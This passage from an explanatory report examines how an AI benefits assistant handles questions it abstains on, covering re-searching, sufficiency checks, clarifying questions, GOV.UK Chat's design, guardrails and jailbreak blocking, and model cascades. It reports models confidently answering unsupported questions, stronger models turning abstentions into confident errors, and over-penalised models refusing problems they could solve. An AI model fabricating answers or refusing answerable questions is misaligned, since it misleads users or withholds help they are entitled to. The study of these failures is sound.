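The benefits assistant immediately makes a second attempt at two kinds of questions it abstains on. It runs another search for the 105 a day that it marks NO_EVIDENCE, and it asks the user for the missing fact in the 60 a day that it marks AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION.

### Searching again

A system that answers from memory can wait until it abstains to run its first search, which avoids searches on questions it already handles well. The benefits assistant searches before every answer, so a second search has to differ from the first. It could retrieve 20 passages instead of 5, or reword the question in the terms the guidance uses. A user who writes "money for looking after my mum" may not get an answer until the assistant searches for "carer's payment".

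A search engine usually returns the closest passages it can find, whether or not they contain the answer. The assistant has to check after each search whether the text answers the question, and stop after a set number of attempts. Without that check, a second search can turn a correct abstention into a wrong answer, because models abstain less when they have text to work from. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that without retrieved text, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question, but with it, on only 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable because the text answered many of the questions, but the models also answered when it didn't.

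### Testing whether the text is enough

Joren and colleagues proposed testing whether a question has sufficient context, meaning that the retrieved text supports at least one plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. Text that gives only Bob's mother's birthplace isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

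This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can run it on every new question. But text with a wrong answer can pass. For example, a page with last winter's heating payment counts as sufficient for a question about the amount, so the assistant has to check dates separately.

To automate the test, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It correctly labelled 93% of 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had already labelled. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient texts and rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones.

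Suppose a wider search finds the answer for 40 of the benefits assistant's 105 NO_EVIDENCE questions, and the guidance has no answer to the other 65. At those error rates, the check would pass about 37 of the 40 and wrongly pass about 5 of the 65. If the assistant answers all 42 and gets 95% of the 37 right, it gives about 35 right answers and 7 wrong ones. That error rate of about 17% is higher than its usual 11%, but still within the 20% limit set by the agency's costs. If the assistant skipped the check and answered all 105, it would give at most 38 right answers and at least 67 wrong ones.

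In the study, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the text was insufficient. When they didn't answer correctly, they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Models that did so must have answered at least about a fifth to a third of these questions wrongly. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model remembered the answer or used a clue in the text to fill a gap in its knowledge.

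A rule to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would discard those right answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicts whether an answer is wrong. The operator sets a threshold on its output. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were right by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on a hard set of questions that require several facts, where the fitted model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

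This combination is less useful for the benefits desk, which counts an answer as wrong if the guidance doesn't support it, even if the answer happens to be true. The desk's system should abstain whenever the text is insufficient, however confident the model is. Confidence becomes useful when the text is sufficient, because models made mistakes in that case too.

### Partial evidence and altered names

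The models in that study date from 2024, but at least one newer model has the same weakness. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions that the accompanying text could not answer. With a plain prompt, the model abstained on 5% of them. Adding a sufficiency check raised that to 71%, but also made the model abstain on half of a separate set of answerable questions, where its accuracy fell from 91% to 45%. This version of the check did not use the model's confidence. An operator should test a sufficiency check on answerable questions from its own service before adopting it.

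Nguyen and colleagues' own method changes the names in both the question and the text. In one example, the question is what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the text mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. GPT-5.1 and the other models in the study tend to fill such gaps from memory. The method replaces Bale with an invented person, asks the question again, and translates any invented names in the new answer back to the originals. It does this with three sets of names and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the three new answers match it. Only one matched in the Bale example, so the system abstained.

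With this method, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70% of the unanswerable questions and under 1% of the answerable ones. The second figure is surprisingly low because, in a separate test with passages that supported the answer, only 80% of GPT-5.1's translated answers matched the original. If the mismatches were spread at random, about one in ten answerable questions would have fallen below the threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which repeated sampling and the sufficiency check both favoured answering. Their method abstained on 71% of these, compared with 9% for repeated sampling and 11% for the sufficiency check. Because they chose questions on which the older signals failed, the gap is weak evidence about ordinary questions, but it does suggest that altering names catches some errors the other two methods miss.

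The benefits agency could try this by giving the winter heating payment an invented name in both the question and the passage. If the model took its original answer of £320 from the passage, it should still answer £320. The method requires three extra answers per question, and it hasn't been extended to altering numbers, which many benefit claims depend on.

When a question depends on two facts, text with only one of them can look convincing. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on sequences of four texts for the same question. The first text was unrelated or nearly so, the second had part of the evidence, the third had just enough and the fourth added redundant material. The model learned to abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. The researchers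 compared it with an existing method that trains the model to output a rejection token when the text is insufficient.

| | Boundary training | Rejection token |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on insufficient text | 93% | 93% |
| Answered when the text was just sufficient | 83% | 93% |
| Still favoured answering after redundant text | 72% | 90% |
| Switched to answering at exactly the right text | 81% | 78% |
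| Unsupported answers on separate unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 10.1% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where their method does slightly better. Most services would probably prefer the rejection token, which answered ten points more of the questions with just enough evidence and gave almost as few unsupported answers. The third row matters when widening a search, because more text can make a model less likely to give an answer it already had. An assistant that retrieves 20 passages may therefore do better to pass on only the few that help.

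### When more searching makes things worse

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied systems that keep searching after more searches stop improving their results. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assume something false, such as how many eggs a tiger lays, or leave out a detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. They tested nine models with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question.

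Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades 84% of the time, so a difference of 2.5 points is not strong evidence by itself.

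As Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it abstained less and less on unanswerable ones. The cost per correct result kept rising. An operator who sets a limit of two or three searches would therefore lose little, at least with a model like this one.

The content of the search results seems to matter more than the number of searches. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when the retrieved documents contained only material that appeared to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when the documents contained only signs that the question had no answer. The questions in the two groups also differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Signs that a question has no answer are rare, since people mostly write down what they know. When Xie and colleagues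 added ten artificial documents per question containing this kind of evidence, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the search engine ranked many of the new documents too low to reach the models.

A benefits agency has an advantage over a service that searches Wikipedia because it writes its own guidance. It can add a line such as "The government has not yet set next year's rates" to the page on current rates, where a search will find it. The line also gives the assistant something useful to tell the user.

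Changing the prompt had a larger effect in the study. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50% to 60%, and adding examples raised it to 63%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than 2 points in both cases. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question when it followed several answerable ones in the same conversation. An agency that tests its assistant only with single questions would miss this effect.

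### When only the user has the missing fact

The models did worst on questions with a missing detail, such as which Georgia the user means. Search can't supply that detail. On average the models abstained on 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it, even though a request for clarification counted as an abstention.

A sufficiency check can also miss the problem, because Joren and colleagues define text as sufficient if it covers every reading of an ambiguous question. The passage on the couple's rate would pass because it covers both permanent and temporary separations, but the assistant still has no information on which kind the user has had. The assistant needs a separate check on the question, such as working out the answer for each plausible value of the missing fact to see whether the answers differ.

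That check should also confirm that the user's reply could lead to an answer. If no passage mentions part-time study, asking the part-time student who wants housing support how many hours a week they study won't help answer their question. The assistant should instead abstain or give the part of the answer it can support.

If only two answers are possible, the assistant can often give both instead of asking which case applies: "The couple's rate ends if the separation is permanent and continues if it is temporary." This works less well for a question like "How much will I get?", where the answer may depend on income, rent and the number of children. Then it is better to ask the user for these facts, starting with the one that rules out the most possibilities.

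Consumer chatbots already sometimes ask users for missing information. For *Can AI answer your money questions?*, the consumer organisation Which? asked five AI tools how much its testers could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only for salary.

Suppose the benefits assistant asks 60 users for a missing fact, 45 reply, and 40 of those replies lead to an answer. With the 42 questions answered after a second search, that leaves 148 of the original 230 unanswered. The agency should keep recording all 230 as abstentions and log the later answers separately. If it recorded only the final outcome, a change to the search limit would look like a change in how often the model is unsure.

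### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, built by the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), uses most of these methods. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services using only guidance published on GOV.UK, the government website that GDS runs. GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 and has since moved the system to Anthropic's Claude models.

DSIT, the department responsible for GDS, published the official record *GOV.UK Chat* in October 2025. It describes the version of the system that GDS was then testing in its mobile app. Software first rejects any question that contains personal data, such as phone or card numbers. A language model then classifies the question. If the model decides to answer, the system searches about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages, and the model writes an answer from the results, with links to its sources.

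GOV.UK Chat's classification step is called a question router. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the model works out what the user wants, then chooses from a fixed set of response strategies. It treats a greeting differently from a request for advice, and only questions that GOV.UK content can answer should go on to the search. The router also helps users ask clearer questions and offers them a next step when the system can't help. For example, Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that if someone asks who will win the World Cup, the system replies that it can't answer and invites another question.

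If GOV.UK has only part of the answer, the system gives that part and points the user to the most relevant guidance. GDS considers a partial answer, or no answer, better than a misleading one. A partial answer is often the most useful reply a system can give, as long as the user can see which part is missing.

Two layers of guardrails check the user's question and the finished answer. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, GDS's developer documentation, the first uses a language model to check whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, and the model returns pass or fail. The second uses a model to compare the answer with a numbered list of rules, covering matters such as personal data and political rhetoric, and return the numbers of any that the answer breaks. According to DSIT's record, this layer also checks for advice, unsuitable tone and poor quality.

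Most of these blocks are refusals, although a block for poor quality may be closer to an abstention. The system needs to record the two separately, as Google does in its list of reasons for skipping an answer. An answer can also pass a check for tone and personal data even when the guidance doesn't support it. DSIT mentions an assessment of whether the system can probably answer a question, but doesn't explain how the assessment works.

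GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of the system. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Users made 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, and GDS reports that the guardrails stopped them all. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which puts a practical limit on how many extra searches and checks the system could run.

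Measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits both its own improvements and better models, but doesn't separate their effects. The test is strict, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. GDS notes that many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. It's unclear whether assessors also mark the system's deliberate partial answers as inaccurate. If they do, the accuracy score drops when the system sensibly answers only part of a question.

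In the website pilot, some people phrased their questions in ways that the system couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. GDS responded by making the system ask a clarifying question when a question was ambiguous. GDS now reports that the system answers 88% of in-scope questions, but it hasn't published the earlier rate, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unknown. Some users also wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, and GDS is working on handing such users over to departments' own staff.

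GDS quietly made the system available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that performance was the same as in the recent pilot. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described new work to help people, especially those with little experience of AI, ask their first question, but gave no new accuracy figure or answer rate.

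Outsiders soon found mistakes. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, tested the system in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the system correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest doesn't by itself require a tax return. But it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, though it may. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes a test by the tax expert Dan Neidle, in which the system said that tax-free childcare has no upper income limit, when the limit is £100,000.

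In another of LITRG's questions, the user wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment. The system answered no, although the rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, and the user had mentioned only a pension. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line. The system could have asked about other income, or opened with the condition: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

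LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax, but it asked far fewer questions than GDS and only about one subject. Neidle's examples can't be used to estimate an error rate either, since he published them to illustrate a criticism. But they show that a system with a 90% accuracy score still makes serious errors, and that some appear in a confidently worded first sentence.

### Reading an answer rate of 88%

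At face value, the 88% means that GOV.UK Chat leaves about one in eight in-scope questions unanswered. By contrast, the general chatbots that the Open Data Institute tested with more than 22,000 questions about UK public services tried to answer every one and rarely gave "don't know" as an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

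Outsiders can't learn more from the figure without knowing what counts as an answer, and GDS hasn't published a definition. For example, if the benefits assistant's 30 OUT_OF_SCOPE questions are the only ones out of scope, 970 remain, and four reasonable definitions give four different rates for the same day.

| What counts as answered | Questions | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the first reply | 770 | 79% |
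| Also answers after a second search | 812 | 84% |
| Also answers after the user supplies a fact | 852 | 88% |
| Also clarifying questions that led to no answer | 872 | 90% |

The percentage also depends on which questions count as "in scope". If the assistant's router labelled 50 of the remaining unanswered questions as out of scope, the 88% in the third row would rise to 93%, even though no more people would have received an answer.

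The rate also doesn't show whether the system should have answered the other 12%. "In scope" might mean that GOV.UK contains the answer, in which case every unanswered question is a failure. If it means only that the question concerns government services, some of those abstentions are correct. At the benefits desk, 118 in-scope questions remain unanswered under the definition used for the 88% rate, and the guidance has no answer to at least 60 of them. Raising the rate to 95% would mean answering some of those 60 without support from the guidance.

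GDS doesn't say whether the 90% covers only the answers the system gave, or whether both published figures come from the same set of questions. If both are true, multiplying the figures implies that 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12% get none. GDS could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing separate counts of full answers, partial answers and clarifying questions, and by having its experts check a sample of the unanswered questions to see how many they could answer from GOV.UK.

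## Passing uncertain cases to another model

After the second search and the clarifying questions, 148 of the benefits assistant's 230 daily abstentions remain. In 20 of these, software withheld a draft answer because of LOW_CONFIDENCE. A stronger model might do better with the same passages.

A cascade is a chain of models, usually from cheap to expensive, in which each passes on the cases it is unsure of. It works like this:

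1. The first model drafts an answer, and the system calculates a confidence score for it.
2. If the score is above an upper threshold, the system returns the answer and stops.
3. If the score falls between the upper threshold and a lower one, the system drops the draft and sends the question to the next model, which has its own thresholds.
4. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system abstains for the whole chain, and no other model sees the question.
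5. The last model has nobody to pass the question to, so it answers or abstains.

Many cascades skip step 4 and let only the last model abstain. Others never abstain at all.

Suppose the assistant's current model costs 0.2p per question and a stronger one costs 1.6p. An eightfold gap is realistic. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid about eight times as much for GPT-5.6 Terra as for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same work, though the costs of Google's equivalent pair differed only threefold.

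| Sent to the stronger model | Questions | Daily model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | £2.00 |
| LOW_CONFIDENCE abstentions | 20 | £2.32 |
| All abstentions | 230 | £5.68 |
| Every question, skipping the first model | 1,000 | £16.00 |

The agency could easily afford to send all 230 questions to the stronger model, but the extra errors would probably cost more than running the model. A wrong answer costs the agency 10 units and a question left to staff costs 2, so each right answer from the stronger model saves 2 units and each wrong one adds 8. The guidance settles 80 of the 230 questions, so the stronger model could save at most 160 units. Answering 20 of the other 150 would cancel that saving, and the first model answers a quarter of the unanswerable questions it receives.

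The 20 LOW_CONFIDENCE cases are better candidates. When staff graded the assistant's drafts on past questions, 12 of the 20 that the threshold withheld were wrong. Suppose the stronger model answers 14 of the 20, gets 12 right and abstains on the other 6. The loss is 2 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 32 units, compared with 40 if all 20 went to staff. One more wrong answer among the 14 would raise the loss to 42, which is worse than sending them all to staff. Even with 14 more questions answered, 134 of the original 230 remain unanswered.

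### Abstaining early

To choose the thresholds, an operator has to weigh errors, model costs and abstentions against each other. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, add them up in a single loss:

loss = error rate + u × average cost + v × abstention rate.

An error counts only if the system gives the wrong answer to the user. The weights u and v express how much cost and abstention matter compared with an error. For the benefits agency, v is 0.2, because an unanswered question is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer.

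They used this loss to compare cascades where only the last model can abstain with cascades where the first model can too, which they call early abstention. Early abstention can save money because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a very low score from the small model suggests that the large one would also abstain. Suppose the large model abstains on 30% of questions. The small model flags a fifth of those, and the large model would abstain on 80% of everything the small model flags. The small model then abstains early on 7.5% of all questions. The large model would have abstained on most of these anyway (6% of all questions) and answered the rest (1.5%). If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the total cost falls by almost 7% and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

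Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 pairs of models, including several sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on six benchmarks. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points. The combined loss fell by only 2.2% on average. The change in loss ranged from a 7.3% drop on XSum, a summarisation test where abstention rose by 11 points, to a 2.0% rise on TriviaQA, a trivia test. The benefit came largely from settings that gave cost a lot of weight and abstention little.

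The average error rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.0%. If these are shares of all questions, as in the loss, then a 4.1-point rise in abstention and a 0.7-point drop in errors mean 3.4 points fewer right answers. On 1,000 questions at the benefits agency's costs, avoiding 7 errors would save 56 units, but losing 34 right answers would cost 68. The agency's own results could differ, because the averages include settings where abstention carries almost no penalty and the agency would fit the thresholds to its own weights. But its models cost only a few pounds a day, so it has little reason to let the first model abstain for the whole chain.

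### Promising a level of agreement

An operator may want a guaranteed accuracy more than a low overall loss. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of judge models designed to provide such a guarantee. Each judge compares two responses to a request and picks the better one, and the operator chooses how often the verdicts should agree with most people, such as 85% of the time.

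One way to estimate a judge's confidence is to show it a few examples of one person's past choices and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from four other people. Averaging the probabilities from the five runs gives a confidence that is low if the simulated people disagree. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to under 10.

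Like Dong and Shinnou, Jung and colleagues set thresholds using an upper limit on the error rate, which they calculate from 500 comparisons that people have judged. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step until the limit exceeds the target. Because the order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure, each step can use the full allowed chance of error. If the benefits agency tested its five thresholds this way, instead of dividing the 5% among them, the limit at 0.85 would be 9.9%, just under its 10% target. It could then answer 700 of 1,000 questions instead of 600.

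On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people rate chatbots' replies, GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo gave verdicts on 63% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo gave only 17.5% of those verdicts. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the promised 90%. People disagreed with each other more on the comparisons where the cascade abstained, so at least some of its abstentions were on matters of taste.

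With all five simulated people, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every comparison. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage dropped only from 63% to 61%. When the target was 80%, the cascade with one simulated person covered 78% of comparisons at about a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's cost.

All of these judges are now obsolete, but the threshold method is still in use. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) builds on it for cascades that answer questions. Results with newer judges have been mixed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) ran the cascade with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, again with a target of 85%. Even with an improved confidence score, the cascade met the target in 95% of runs on AlpacaEval and 93% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79% on TL;DR and 52% on HH-RLHF. Some runs will miss by chance because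 a test set is finite, but the results vary so much between datasets that an operator should check whether the cascade meets its target on the operator's own data before relying on it.

### Training models to hesitate

A cascade can use models of the same size. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of one small model that differed only in how readily they answered. In their method, reinforced hesitation, a right answer earns 1 point in training, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a penalty fixed for each copy. The cascade asks the copy with the highest penalty first, then moves to copies with lower and lower penalties until one of them answers.

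They trained copies with penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 and tested them on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 alone | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1 |
| Penalty 1 alone | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 1 |
| Penalty 0 alone | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none | 1 |
| Cascade 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
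| Cascade 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | about 0.1% | 1.58 |

Adding the last copy, which almost always answers, raised the share of right answers by 1.4 points and the share of wrong ones by 3.1. It gave wrong answers to more than two-thirds of the abstained cases it received. If the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, it would be better to stop before that copy.

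The four-copy cascade also barely improves on the penalty-1 copy alone. It gets 0.9 percentage points more right and 0.6 points more wrong, and it takes 50% more calls. Mohamadi and colleagues compare their cascades mainly with majority voting over 16 samples, which got 91% right but took about ten times as many calls.

They also tried asking the same copy again whenever it abstained. This worked well on logic puzzles where each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With up to 64 attempts, the penalty-1 copy's correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. A new attempt at a puzzle may find a line of reasoning that the previous one missed. But if the guidance has no rule on part-time students, asking the benefits assistant again can't supply one, and each attempt gives it another chance to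 make up an answer.

Choosing the penalties takes trial and error. At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model that was right on 70% of its answers before training still answered 94% of problems at a penalty of about 3. At a penalty of about 9, it stopped answering, even on problems it had always solved. Each level of caution currently needs its own training run. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

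### Switching to slower reasoning

A cascade can also use roughly the same model twice, first for a quick answer and then with time to reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, did this for decisions with a fixed list of labels, such as tagging a question with one of the agency's twelve benefits. A fine-tuned model assigns a probability to every label without writing anything. The system then calculates the margin between the two most likely labels:

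margin = ln p₁ − ln p₂.

If the model gives housing 48% and disability 44%, the margin is only 0.09. With 90% and 5%, it is 2.9. When the margin is below a threshold, the model without fine-tuning works through the question step by step, and its answer replaces the quick one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 30% of the questions in a validation set would be sent to step-by-step reasoning.

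On the sets used to develop the method, this recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy gained by reasoning about every question, with 27–58% as many tokens as reasoning about them all. Choosing the same share of questions at random recovered only 20–35%, so the margin was a good guide to which questions needed reasoning. A model with 31 billion parameters took 0.04 seconds for a quick answer and 7.4 seconds with reasoning, so it would average about 2.3 seconds per question if it reasoned about 30% of them.

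Reasoning helped most with dates and comparisons of numbers, where accuracy rose from around 60% to nearly 100%. A benefits desk gets many questions of this kind, such as whether someone claimed within 13 weeks of losing a job. On other tasks, reasoning can lower accuracy. On a public benchmark of 13 tasks, the fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.7% with quick answers, while the original model scored 72.8% with reasoning. Combining the two lowered the score to 74.0%. An operator should compare both models on the low-margin cases before paying for the slower one.

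### Sending the reason along

The next model in a chain usually gets only the question. That is enough if every model does the same job, but in some systems a coordinator hands requests to several specialised models, and the coordinator also needs the reason a model abstained.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, studied such a system at the e-commerce company Shopify. Merchants ask an assistant about their shops, and a coordinator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes each request to a smaller model, such as one that builds lists of customers or one that reports on sales and other figures. Xie and colleagues trained both of these smaller models to return one of four reasons and a short explanation when they can't carry out a request.

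| Reason | Example request | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | Asks what would indicate interest |
| Insufficient input | Customers who bought French horns, trombones or trumpets | Asks which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | Male customers aged 30 to 50 | Explains that it can't filter by age or gender, and suggests other criteria |
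| Misrouting | Customers who visited several times but never bought anything | Has another model tag the repeat visitors first |

Before this training, the customer model responded to the request for men aged 30 to 50 by searching for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". It found none, so the assistant told the merchant that no such customers existed. A more capable model couldn't have fulfilled the request either, because the necessary filters didn't exist.

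After training, the smaller models handled 78.9% of requests correctly, up from 68.5%. Listing the four reasons in their prompts without training raised the share only to 70.5%. Nearly all of the gain from training came from the customer model, where about 24% of requests called for abstention, compared with under 2% for the model that reports figures. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, experts rated 84% of the whole assistant's responses as successful, up from 71.5%. The smaller models were right to abstain in 93% of the cases where they did so, but they failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have.

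None of these comparisons includes a model that abstains without giving a reason, so it isn't clear how much the reasons contributed. The examples still give good reason to think they help, because a coordinator that received only "UNKNOWN" would have no basis for choosing between questioning the merchant and trying another model.

Training cost $3,293 in total, including labelling the data, whereas checking every request with a judge model would cost about $90,000 a month for 10 million requests.

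The system can also use the benefits assistant's reasons for abstaining to avoid passing questions to a stronger model that couldn't help. With CONFLICTING_EVIDENCE, for instance, the stronger model would read the same two passages and would have no authority to decide which one applies.

### When the stronger model is no better informed

Cascades depend on the stronger model being right where the weaker one is unsure. Passing a question on improves accuracy only when the second model corrects a wrong answer, and it reduces accuracy when the second model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If both models would be right or both wrong, running the second uses more compute without changing accuracy.

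Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a confidence score helps. Let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of questions that the first and second models get right. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score, or how well it ranks that model's right answers above its wrong ones, and A₂ is how well the same score ranks the second model's answers. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, the average gain in accuracy over all possible rates of escalation is

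π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the first model gets 70% of questions right, the second gets 80%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score doesn't predict the second model's mistakes at all, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.21 × 0.3, or 6.3 percentage points. If it predicts them as well as it predicts the first model's, A₂ is also 0.8 and the gain drops to 6.3 − 4.8 = 1.5 points. A low score is therefore much more useful when it identifies questions that are hard for the first model in particular than when it identifies questions that are hard for every model.

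Bouchard then tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same money. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when simulated scores were very good at detecting the current model's mistakes, but the gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard a question was for the other models. An agency that has two models should therefore expect little gain in accuracy from adding a third.

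Rao and Callison-Burch found even smaller gains among judges, and looked at why. They used Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, as a cheap first stage before several language models. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had often disagreed about these cases, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. Cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the fallback was a fast, low-priced model. With more expensive fallbacks, the gain over the best judge of either kind was at most 1.7 points. However, the cascades often matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

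A second model that makes different mistakes from the first can be more useful than one that is more accurate overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that begin with their most accurate model, so uncertain cases go to models that are less accurate on average. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the first model sent 20–30% of cases to the others, and it eventually fell as the first model sent more. For another type, sending any cases to the others made the results worse.

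These studies mostly concern questions that have an answer. The benefits desk faces a greater danger from questions that its guidance doesn't settle. If the first model abstains because no passage covers part-time students, giving the same passages to a stronger model adds no evidence. But the stronger model may draw on more general information about benefits and write a more convincing guess. The system can then replace an "I don't know" with a confident error, and the user can't tell that the first model abstained.

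Stronger models also aren't reliably better at abstaining. In AbstentionBench, model size made hardly any difference. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) gave models a choice between a wrong answer and "NA", and Llama 3.1 8B appears to have chosen "NA" more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on every dataset. If the small model passed the questions it abstained on to the large one, the large one would answer some of them wrongly.

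The agency can reduce this risk by sending a NO_EVIDENCE case to a stronger model only if that model has something new, such as a different set of documents or a calculator for dates. The stronger model should also use the first model's schema, so that it can return UNKNOWN and has to cite a passage for every answer. A citation doesn't prove that the passage supports the answer, so the agency should first test the stronger model on a few hundred questions that the guidance is known not to settle and count how many it answers. For the agency, each of those answers cancels out the benefit of four correct ones.

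## Passing uncertain cases to people

The benefits assistant abstains 230 times a day, and 134 of these cases remain unanswered after the second search, the clarifying questions and the stronger model. In 30 of them, the question belongs to another organisation, and the assistant only has to name that organisation. In another 15, the user never replied to the clarifying question, so a caseworker would lack the same information the assistant does. The other 89 go to staff: 63 questions with no evidence in the guidance, 15 with conflicting passages, 6 with a low confidence score and 5 where the user's reply didn't resolve the uncertainty.

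### What to hand over

A caseworker who receives only the user's question has to start from scratch and may repeat searches that the assistant has already run. For the part-time student who asked about housing support, a more useful handover might look like this:

```json
{
  "question": "I'm studying part-time from September. Can I get housing support?",
  "passages": ["housing-12"],
  "searches": ["housing support part-time student", "help with rent while studying"],
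  "reason": "NO_EVIDENCE",
  "missing": "whether part-time students can claim",
  "told_user": "A member of staff will reply by Thursday.",
  "draft": null
}
```

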